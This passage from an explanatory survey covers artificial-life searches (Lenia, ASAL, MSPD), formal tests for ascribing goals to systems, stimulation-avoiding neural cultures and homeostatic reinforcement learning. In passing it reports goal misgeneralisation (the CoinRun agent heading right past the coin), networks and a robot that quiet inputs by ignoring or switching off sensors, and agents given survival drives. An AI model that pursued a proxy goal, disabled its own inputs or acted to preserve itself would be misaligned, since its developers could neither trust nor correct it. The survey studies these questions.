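The search had an objective, so the work does not show that robust behaviour arises without one. Even with that objective, most of the settings the search produced failed the test. The patterns do not learn during their existence, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they plan. A large neural network might do both, and might represent an objective explicitly. Hamon and colleagues call it "far from trivial" to transfer insights from Lenia to very large AI systems. Researchers have proposed formal tests for the separate question of whether an observer may still attribute goals to such a pattern.

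*Flow-Lenia* (2022) introduces a version of Lenia in which the update rule can move matter around but cannot create or destroy it. As a result, few patterns can spread across the whole grid, and even random search finds compact creatures. The update rule's parameters can travel with the matter, so several species with different rules can share a world and compete for material. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) presents this as a setting for intrinsic evolution, in which no outside fitness function scores the patterns. The researchers still choose the physics, and the paper notes that conserving mass restricts the kinds of pattern that can emerge.

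### Whose idea of "interesting"

Any search that keeps some patterns and discards others needs a standard. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) argue in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* that there is no one true standard of interesting diversity, because it depends on the observer and the observer's motives. Chan's catalogue reflects his own sense of beauty and novelty. The obstacle search reflects an interest in locomotion, so a beautiful pattern that stayed still would have counted for little.

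*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an AI model to judge simulations. Its method, ASAL, comes from Sakana AI, MIT and other groups, and mostly uses CLIP, a neural network trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or phrase into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives matching pictures and phrases similar vectors. If *v*(*T*) is the vector for a simulation's picture at time *T*, the inner product ⟨*v*(*T*), *v*(*T′*)⟩ measures how similar CLIP's vectors are at the two times.

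ASAL can search in three ways. In a target search, the researcher types a phrase, or a series of phrases for successive moments, and the program looks for the simulation whose pictures match best. In an open-endedness search, it compares each moment with the most similar earlier one and looks for the simulation with the lowest average similarity:

minimise the average over *T* of max ⟨*v*(*T*), *v*(*T′*)⟩, taken over all earlier times *T′* < *T*

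The illumination search applies the same idea across simulations, collecting a set in which each simulation looks as different as possible from the one most like it.

The target search, given the phrases "one cell" and then "two cells", found a rule under which a cell-like shape copies itself. In a simulation of interacting particles, it could produce "a caterpillar" only with at least 1,000 particles. The illumination search found Lenia creatures that nobody had seen before, many resembling bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, the same search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle.

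Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in the Game of Life's family for open-endedness. Conway's game ranked in the top 5%, which is reassuring, though as many as about 13,000 rules may have scored higher. They did not try this search in Lenia because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain there. Each score covers only a finite run, so a high score cannot establish that a world will keep producing new things.

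Kumar and colleagues openly use CLIP as a stand-in for a human observer, and its measure of novelty comes from what people photograph, draw and describe online. CLIP processes only images, so a pattern in ASAL counts as a caterpillar if it looks like one, whether or not it could survive a collision. But when Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with a comparison of raw pixels, the collections looked clearly less diverse to them, so CLIP does capture something that people care about. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ASAL++, in which a second model, Google's Gemma 3, replaces the person in proposing each new target for the search.

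Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, object that such judges are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity. They replace the judge with an explicit formula. The program follows many small parts of a simulation and records how each one moves during a short window of time. It then measures how much these movements differ from part to part, which gives one number per window and so a curve *h* over the whole run. Finally, it smooths the curve over longer and longer stretches and adds up how much each round of smoothing changes it:

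MSPD = weighted average over scales *r* of ‖*h*ᵣ − *h*ᵣ₊‖² / (‖*h*ᵣ‖² + *η*²)

Here *h*ᵣ is the curve smoothed at scale *r*, *h*ᵣ₊ is the curve at the next coarser scale, and *η* is a small constant that keeps faint curves from producing large scores. A world scores zero if nothing moves or if its parts always differ by the same amount. The score rises when differences come and go on several timescales, as when a group splits and its pieces move in different directions.

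This standard also favors some kinds of patterns over others. In the calibration tests, a single blob moving coherently scored only about 0.00000005, though the Bordeaux group had searched for just this kind of compact body that keeps moving. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues say that the measure captures one aspect of complexity and depends on which parts the researcher follows and how they are weighted.

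In nine of ten runs, a search in Flow-Lenia guided by the formula found a setting that scored higher than the typical random one. This mainly shows that a search can raise the score. A more informative test restarted simulations from saved moments with fresh randomness. In all ten runs, moments when the parts' movements differed more led to more varied futures.

The researchers also looked for frustration, a physics term for competing interactions that keep a system from settling. Some physicists consider it a mark of life. The researchers temporarily walled off regions of the grid in Flow-Lenia and shuffled sections of the space in a world of interacting particles, then checked how much this changed each world's later course. The effect was larger than in random worlds in eight of ten Flow-Lenia runs and six of seven particle-world runs, but neither result was statistically significant at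 the usual threshold.

They compared the futures in both tests using a neural network that encodes images, so the evaluation still depended on a learned judgment. They have not yet compared the formula with ASAL on a shared task. They also dropped a planned claim that the formula yields worlds as rich as those found with neural-network judges, because they had no workable way to measure this.

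## Tests for whether a physical system is an agent with a goal

A Lenia pattern that gets past obstacles looks as if it has a goal, although it contains no target. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and Manuel Baltieri have spent several years working out when an observer is justified in describing a physical system as having a goal. They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

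### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws that govern its parts. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. People usually take the intentional stance towards a chess program, because hardly anyone could predict its next move from the voltages in the chip. In Dennett's view, we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

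Researchers still disagree about simple cases. Some textbooks count a thermostat as an agent, while other writers say it only behaves like one in some ways. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) see a similar dispute in current arguments about language models. They set the dispute aside and ask what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, whether or not it is a "true" one. The 2009 definition of agency, by contrast, requires the system's norms to be its own.

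### Reading beliefs off a machine's states

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with beliefs and leave goals for later. Their machine has a set of internal states and receives one input per time step. A rule *γ*(*y′* | *y*, *s*) gives the probability that it moves from state *y* to state *y′* when the input is *s*. An observer who wants to interpret the machine adds two things:

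- a model *φ*(*s* | *h*), which gives the probability of each input if some hidden fact *h* about the world is true;
- an interpretation map *ψ*(*h* | *y*), which gives the degree of belief in *h* that the observer assigns to the machine when it is in state *y*.

The observer cannot choose these freely. Whenever the machine changes state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' theorem yields from the old belief and the input. For a finite machine and a hidden fact that stays fixed, the consistency equation is:

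*ψ*(*h* | *y*) · *φ*(*s* | *h*) = *ψ*(*s* | *y*) · *ψ*(*h* | *y′*), for every *h*, whenever *γ*(*y′* | *y*, *s*) > 0

Here *ψ*(*s* | *y*) is the probability that the machine, under this interpretation, assigns to the input *s* before receiving it, which is the sum of *ψ*(*h* | *y*) · *φ*(*s* | *h*) over all *h*. The left side of the equation is the old belief times the likelihood of the input, and the right side is the probability of the input times the new belief.

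One of their examples is a machine with three states, which can be illustrated with an urn that contains either only black balls or only white ones. At each step someone draws a ball, shows it to the machine and puts it back. The machine starts in a state called *blank*. A black ball moves it to state *B* and a white ball to state *W*, where it stays as long as the balls are the same colour. The observer reads *blank* as a belief of 0.5 in each kind of urn, *B* as certainty that the urn is black, and *W* as certainty that it is white.

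Suppose the machine is in *blank* and sees a black ball. For the hypothesis "black urn", the left side of the equation is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The machine's probability of seeing a black ball is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and its new belief in "black urn" is 1, so the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For "white urn", both sides are 0, so the interpretation passes.

Now suppose a fault sends the machine from *blank* to *W* in 10% of cases after a black ball. The equation must hold for that move too, but for "black urn" the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the interpretation fails. It would also fail if the fault occurred once in a million steps, because the equation depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are.

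If the machine is in *B* and its input is a white ball, both sides are 0 whatever it does next, because the interpretation gives that input probability zero. Bayes' theorem doesn't define an update for such an event, so the machine can then jump to any state at random and still count as consistent.

The equation does not include the urn's true contents. If someone connected the machine to a traffic light instead, the same interpretation would still be consistent, but the beliefs it attributes to the machine would be wrong. Virgo and his co-authors intended this, because a person can also reason correctly from a false picture of the world.

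Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other on every input, it has only trivial interpretations, in which every state stands for the same belief. Taken literally, this would rule out a nontrivial interpretation of any physical device in which noise could cause any transition. To avoid this, an analyst would have to ignore very rare transitions or use a version of the equation for approximate reasoning, which the paper leaves to future work.

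### Adding goals and actions

An agent needs goals as well as beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly. A POMDP specifies the hidden states, the available actions, how each action changes the hidden state, what the sensors are likely to register, and the reward for each combination of state and action. The best policy chooses actions according to the current belief about the hidden state.

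On their definition, an observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if its states map consistently to beliefs and if it always takes the best action for the belief assigned to it:

*ω*(*m*) = *π**(*ψ*(*m*))

Here *ω*(*m*) is the machine's output in state *m*, *ψ*(*m*) is the belief assigned to that state, and *π** is the best policy. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the POMDP an agent, so whether a machine counts as an agent depends partly on how it is interpreted.

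They illustrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik published with its solution in 1978. The machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1 rather than 2. At *m* = 0.5 the machine takes action 2. In the POMDP, this action leaves hidden state 1 unchanged with probability 0.5 and turns hidden state 2 into hidden state 1 with probability 0.4. The belief in state 1 should therefore fall to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45.

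The sensor then registers a 1, which has probability 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. Bayes' theorem raises the belief to (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648. The machine reaches the same value by following the rule *m′* = 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60), without performing the Bayesian calculation.

The machine never receives the POMDP's rewards, which are part of the interpretation and need no physical counterpart. Similarly, a trained agent can keep acting as it did after its developers stop the training, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the right without further reward.

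### One behaviour, many goals

An observer can interpret the urn machine in more than one way. If the observer reads *blank* as a belief of 0.9 in a black urn, both sides of the equation for a black ball become 0.9 × 1, and everything else works as before. The observer cannot tell from the machine whether it started out undecided or nearly sure.

Two observers can also interpret the same machine as solving different problems. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of two inputs, say heads and tails, with both counts starting at 1. One observer may treat it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. After three heads and one tail, the counts are 4 and 2, so the estimated chance of heads is 4/6, or about 67%. Another observer may treat it as deciding between two particular coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of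 the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by three, so the same state, with a difference of 2 between the counts, represents 90% confidence in that coin. Both interpretations are consistent. Like every machine, this one also has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to find out.

McGregor and colleagues prove a stronger result about goals. For any deterministic behaviour, an observer can imagine an environment and a goal for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. They assume the observer knows what the system would do after every possible series of inputs, and they define a goal as making some event happen at least once. The construction is almost trivial, because success requires the system to do exactly what it does, and the first deviation makes success permanently impossible.

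They describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem". Behaving optimally for some goal does not distinguish agents from other systems, since a deterministic rock does so too. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), supplies the mathematics. It explains that this approach uses only a system's outward behaviour, whereas the earlier interpretation maps assign beliefs to the system's internal states.

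Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose only an agent's first success matters to it. It has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X, and otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would succeed only in X, and action B only in Y. The best choice is always B, because a success in X would be the agent's second. An observer who inferred beliefs from actions alone might conclude that the agent is sure it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

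The CoinRun agent's behavior can likewise be explained by either a wrong goal or a wrong belief learned in training. The researchers who trained it said that it had learned the goal of going right. An observer could also say that it wants the coin and wrongly believes that coins are always at the right-hand end.

So anyone who hopes to identify a single true goal from a network's weights and behaviour will also need a reason to prefer one interpretation, such as simplicity, the training history or the limits on what the network can compute. McGregor and his co-authors concede that their framework cannot rank interpretations, and suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and reasoning. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague supported McGregor's work on the paper with a grant.

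The result is less damaging for safety than it first appears, because a developer who wants to prevent harm does not have to choose between readings that predict the same behaviour in every situation. Problems arise when two readings predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere, as "get the coin" and "go right" did. No one knows everything a large network would do, so attributing a goal to it means guessing how it would behave in untested situations, and experiments can show if that guess is wrong.

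### Doorstops and detectives

Control theory offers another way to infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Artificial life researchers have since built many robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the original proof covered only some regulators and offer a theorem that covers all of them.

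Take an agent with states *x* and an environment with states *y*. The observer picks a good set *G*, the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as satisfactory. For a thermostat, these might be all pairs in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *R* inside *G* that the pair never leaves once it has entered. The observer can then assign a belief to each state of the agent:

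*ψ*(*x*) = all *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. If the heater is on in *R* only when the room is below 22 °C, a thermostat with its heater on "believes" that the room is between 19 °C and 22 °C. Because the pair never leaves *R*, the belief assigned to the agent's next state will always include the true state of the room. Under the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply its goal is met.

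A doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so the observer assigns it one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in *R*. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects also passes, but the detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use these two cases to explain the robots that have no visible model. Those robots may have models nearly as trivial as the doorstop's. The important difference seems to be how closely a system's states are intertwined with its surroundings, which Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure.

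The observer has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Virgo and his co-authors consider some ways to narrow these choices. One is to let the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists, which would bring the theory closer to autopoiesis.

### Scrambling what a system knows

An earlier test used survival as the standard. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. This definition is meant to separate information that means something to the system from mere correlation.

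They measure existence by a viability function *V*, for which they use negative entropy: *V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), summed over the system's possible states. It is high when the system stays within a few states, as a living body does, and low when it could be in almost any state, as dust could. The test breaks the correlations between system and environment, lets both run for a time *τ*, and compares the outcomes:

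Δ*V* = *V* without scrambling − *V* with scrambling, both at time *τ*

Moving rocks between fields, for example, makes no difference to how many crumble within a year, so information has almost no value to a rock. Information also has little value to a hurricane, which needs a constant flow of energy but would last the next hour about as well over any other patch of warm ocean under cool air. A bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within the year if it is moved to a strange forest, where it cannot find its stores, so its memories carry semantic information. The value of information can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

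To find the amount of semantic information, the researcher scrambles as much information as possible without lowering viability, then measures what is left. This requires a division of the world into system and environment, a starting distribution, a timescale, a viability function and a method of scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss choosing the division and timescale automatically, by looking for those that give the most semantic information.

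The test gives an unhelpful answer for a trained network. If someone feeds a game-playing program the wrong screen, it will play badly, but its weights will remain intact. The program's information about the game doesn't help it survive, so it gets the same test result as the rock, however skilfully it pursues the coin or the wall. The answer would change if the researcher defined the system as the running service and its owners shut it down when it performed badly.

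### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also uses interventions, but to test for adaptation instead of survival. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

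In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse should switch to the left.

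A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. It continues to respond to changes in the cheese even when nothing further depends on the cheese, so the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions. These include that the experimenter chooses suitable variables and can change how they depend on one another, and that the agents learn of each change and respond optimally.

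The definition excludes most finished reinforcement-learning policies, because a frozen policy does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. It also excludes a thermostat, which would not change its behavior if someone made the heater cool the room. Kenton and his co-authors do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, and likewise the policy and its training process. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

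CoinRun shows why this is awkward for alignment. When the researchers put coins in other places during training, they got a different policy, so under the test, the training process would count as adapting to the coin. The trained policy that ran past the coin would not count as an agent, even though it is what its developers would deploy. Language models are harder to classify, since a model with fixed weights may still change its actions after reading that the controls now work differently.

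### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's standard of prediction and put a number on it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, states how much better the hypothesis "this system is pursuing *U*" predicts its choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among *n* options it is:

MEG(*π*) = the maximum over *β* of E[log *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)], where *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) is proportional to exp(*β* · E[*U* | *d*, *s*])

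The average is over the situations *s* and choices *d* that occur under the system's policy *π*. The model *π*ᵦ describes an imperfect agent pursuing *U*, and *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random. Varying *β* makes it possible to identify an agent that makes mistakes as well as a perfect one.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time, and let *U* be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model has *β* = log 2, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, because the measure is sensitive to systematic behaviour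 in either direction.

If the goal is unknown, a program can search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The researcher must be able to run different policies in the environment and must decide which variables the goal could involve. Restricting the goal to variables about the cheese, for example, excludes the trivial goal used in the no-go theorem, "do exactly what this mouse does".

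If the goal may concern the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. The score also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. On CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin meant reaching the far wall, so the measure could not have distinguished between those two goals.

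### Tests on trained networks

Little of this theory has been applied to large networks yet. The interpretation-map papers prove theorems and analyse small machines on paper. MacDermott and his co-authors tested their measure, MEG, on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, optimal agents scored lower for the goal they had been given, because more policies would have reached it anyway. The team hopes to apply MEG to the internal states of neural networks.

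*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a system closer to present AI, although it does not use MEG. It compares the agent's actions with a goal, but first checks the agent's basic capabilities, because an agent that keeps failing may have a goal and lack the skill to reach it. It then alters the environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. Its performance was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant objects that looked like goals.

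The same researchers trained probes, simple programs that try to recover a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They looked for information relevant to the goal both before and after the model had reasoned about its next move. A probe resembles an interpretation map because an observer assigns meaning to internal states in both cases. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. An interpretation map also requires the states to change from step to step as the assigned beliefs should, and to lead to the actions those beliefs recommend. The title of a 2025 machine-learning paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also refers to the observer's role.

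## Networks and controllers that acquire drives without a task reward

An observer who applies these formal tests starts with a finished system and looks for a goal that describes it. Some artificial life researchers instead build a network or controller, give it no reward for performing any task, and see whether it comes to behave as if it wanted something. How surprising the result is depends on what else the designers built into the system.

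### How a network learns to end a stimulus

In 2001 Shahaf and Marom described a way to train rat neurons grown in a dish. They applied an electric current to one part of the culture and switched it off as soon as a chosen group of neurons elsewhere fired in the desired way. After repeated rounds, the culture produced this response quickly and reliably.

Marom and Shahaf thought that the current made the network try out different connections, and that switching it off kept the connections as they were. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017) questioned this explanation in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*. They asked why training takes several rounds if switching off the current preserves a successful network, and why the current doesn't undo the success in the next round. They proposed that the timing of the current matters, because of a property of neurons that biologists have found in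 animals from insects to humans.

This property is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. If neuron A fires up to about 20 milliseconds before neuron B, the connection from A to B grows stronger. If A fires just after B, the connection grows weaker. In one version of the rule from Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Autopoiesis*, the strength *w* changes as follows when the spikes are *t* milliseconds apart:

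Δ*w* = +0.95ᵗ if A fires before B, and Δ*w* = −0.95ᵗ if A fires after B

Suppose a current makes A fire every 10 milliseconds, and B happens to fire 5 milliseconds after one of A's spikes. The connection from A to B gains 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A then fires again 5 milliseconds after B, and the connection loses about 0.77. If only neighbouring spikes count, the two changes cancel.

Suppose that B's firing switches off the current. A then doesn't fire again, so the connection keeps the strength it gained. When the current returns, A is more likely to make B fire, which ends the current sooner. If B's firing instead switches the current on, A fires just after B, so the connection weakens and A becomes less likely to make B fire. The network therefore strengthens actions that end a stimulus and weakens actions that start one.

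The rule only compares the times of two spikes. It doesn't measure how much stimulation the network receives, and there is no separate reward signal like the one dopamine provides in some other models of learning. Someone watching might still say that the network wants quiet.

Sinapayen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated networks of 100 neurons. They stimulated ten neurons until at least four neurons in one output group fired in the same millisecond while fewer than four fired in another group. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to produce this pattern within 400 seconds, and none learned it without stimulation. The success was partly superficial because both groups became equally active and only the timing of their firing differed.

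The researchers suspected that bursts were the problem. During a burst the whole network fires at once, so spike-timing-dependent plasticity cannot act selectively on the connections that ended the stimulus. The researchers suppressed the bursts and stimulated the network whenever the second group fired. Activity then rose in the first group and fell in the second.

They also connected a network to a simulated robot whose sensors stimulated it near walls. By the end of training, the robot spent 43% of its time close to a wall. With constant stimulation regardless of the robot's position, the figure was 64%, because the extra activity made the robot turn at random. Reducing this stimulation to the average amount the learning robot received raised the figure to more than 80%. The robot learned to avoid walls only when its own movements could end the stimulation.

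### Living neurons, and a second way to get quiet

Masumori and colleagues repeated the work with living cultures of about 50 to 100 rat neurons, far fewer than the 10,000 to 50,000 in Shahaf and Marom's cultures. They first connected the cultures to a virtual robot that moved forward until it neared a wall. Electrodes then stimulated a few input neurons, and the robot turned round if more than five of ten output neurons fired soon afterwards. Over six experiments, the cultures' reaction time dropped rapidly and stayed low. It did not settle in this way when the stimulation stopped at random moments.

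A real robot with two wheels was harder to control. The cultures learned to avoid walls in only two of five runs, counting a drop of at least 30% in reaction time as success. In the three failed runs, the stimulated neurons kept firing as before, but the rest of the culture responded to them less and less. The same decline occurred when the stimulation stopped at random, so the cultures came to respond less to stimulation they could not end.

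A small change to the STDP rule reproduces this effect in simulation. If the rule weakens connections slightly more than it strengthens them, a stimulus that the network cannot stop gradually loses its influence. With the values that worked best, neuron A's connection to B in the earlier example would gain 0.77 and then lose 0.89 in each round. The explanation is incomplete, because the analysis of two neurons predicts this decline only for stimuli that arrive more than about 20 times per second, but the cultures ignored stimuli that came once per second.

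Masumori and colleagues interpret the two responses as a network drawing the boundary of its "self" by making the inputs it can control part of the self and shutting out those it cannot. They call this neural autopoiesis, by analogy with the membrane of the 1974 cell, although the cultures do not make their own neurons in this process.

It matters for alignment that a network can reduce a stimulus either by changing the world or by no longer responding to it. The robot's designers wanted it to avoid walls, but a network that ignores its wall sensors reduces stimulation just as well. Kiefer's cleaning robot does something similar when it switches off its camera. Sinapayen and colleagues acknowledge that such networks could end up cutting off all sources of stimulation, a problem known as the dark room.

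The designers still chose which neurons received the signals, how firing moved the wheels, and, most importantly, which events caused stimulation. If they had connected the same input to a food sensor, the same rule would have trained the robot to avoid food. The plasticity rule made the robot tend to avoid stimulation, and the wiring turned this into a tendency to avoid walls. Designers' control is imperfect in living tissue. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes the changes that stimulation causes in such cultures as relatively random, so researchers must keep checking what a given stimulus does.

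### Reward as the relief of a need

An animal's body produces signals such as hunger and thirst, and no experimenter has to switch them on and off. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, turns such needs into a reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin argue in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it fills a gap in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer decides what is rewarding.

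The theory gives each internal variable *h* a set point *h*\*, the value that is best for the organism. The drive *d* is the distance between the body's present state *H* and its set points. In the simplest version this is ordinary geometric distance, and the reward *r* is the amount by which the drive falls:

*d*(*H*) = √[(*h*₁\* − *h*₁)² + (*h*₂\* − *h*₂)² + …]

*r* = *d*(*H* before) − *d*(*H* after)

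For example, an agent might have a set point of 100 for both energy and water. A meal adds 30 units of energy, and a drink adds 40 units of water.

| Energy and water before | Action | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 100 | Eat | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| 70 and 60 | Eat | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| 70 and 60 | Drink | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 100 and 100 | Eat | 0 | 30 | −30 |

The same meal can be worth 30 to an agent that is only hungry, 10 to one that is also thirsty, and −30 to one that has already eaten enough, which it harms. The thirsty agent gains less because thirst makes up much of its remaining distance from its set point. The reward for eating therefore has a natural limit, unlike the score in a game where every coin adds a point.

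A reward for relieving hunger might seem to encourage an agent to starve itself first. The mathematics prevents this. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. For any path that ends at the set point, the rewards then add up to:

total discounted reward = *d*(*H*₀) − (1 − *γ*) · total discounted drive

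*H*₀ is the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping the drive low over time. Starving reduces reward immediately, and the reward from a later meal is discounted, so it does not fully make up the loss. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the equivalence between seeking reward and staying near the set point depends on this discounting. At *γ* = 1 the last term disappears, and an agent would have no reason to return quickly to the set point.

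Because the agent learns to reduce future drive as well as present drive, it can act before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal heard a bell shortly before being exposed to cold. It learned to shiver at the bell, warming itself slightly above its ideal temperature so that the cold would do less harm.

In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi trained simulated agents with bodies to regulate their internal states. The agents had to move to reach food, and they learned to coordinate their whole bodies without any reward for movement itself. The method also worked with camera images as input and continuous control of movement. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi later extended it to a real robot.

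Training produced the movement, but the designers chose the internal variables, their set points, the effect of food on them and the formula for drive. An agent trained this way still has a reward function, but the reward depends on the state of its body rather than on walking or foraging. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL) (2024)* describes an alternative that Yoshida explored earlier, in which the agent maximises its probability of surviving over many steps. The designer then has fewer set points to choose, but survival becomes the explicit objective.

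Survival was also the subject of "Mortal Agents", a workshop at the Kyoto conference on 6 October 2025. According to ALIFE 2025, the organisers, from Kyoto University, the research institute RIKEN and Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry, wanted to discuss "the intelligence that resists death", drawing on homeostasis and autopoiesis. The robotics researcher Minoru Asada gave the main lecture, "Pain Towards Death or Survival", and other speakers discussed forgetting in artificial minds and reward functions for simulated ecosystems. The reading list included *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024), by Kazuya Horibe and Yoshida.

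The workshop also featured an artist, Takayuki Todo, who had made a four-legged robot that tries to attack visitors and is held back only by a chain, which he calls a "chain of ethics". The robot illustrates the worry about giving machines an interest in their own survival. But a homeostatic reward alone does not make an agent mortal. Unless the designer ends the run when the agent's energy reaches zero, the program continues, so the agent lacks the precariousness of a living cell.

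### Would limited goals make AI safer?

A goal that an agent can overshoot seems to address an old fear in alignment that a machine will pursue one quantity without limit. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas and the pseudonymous Three Laws (2025) complain that alignment researchers have discussed homeostasis very little. They argue that an agent with enough food gains nothing by taking extreme measures to get more, and that an agent with several needs cannot make up for thirst by eating.

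Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested how well existing learning methods handle such goals. The agents moved around a small grid for 400 steps at a time. In one version, every bite of food raised the score. In another, food still earned points, but both hunger and overeating brought penalties. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps each and compared them with random movement and with rules written by hand. The average scores were:

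| Agent | Unlimited food | Homeostasis |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 |
| GPT-4o mini (one trial) | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN almost matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but with a homeostatic goal it did no better than chance. The task was possible, since simple rules earned a positive score. When Pihlakas used the same grid layout in training and testing, DQN's best average rose only to −72.91.

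These results seem to conflict with those of Yoshida and colleagues, whose agents did learn to regulate themselves. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Under drive reduction, a hungry agent is rewarded for every step towards its set point. Pihlakas's agents received points for eating and penalties whenever they were outside a safe range. Nobody has yet compared the two rewards on the same grid, and the average scores do not show whether the agents mostly starved or overate.

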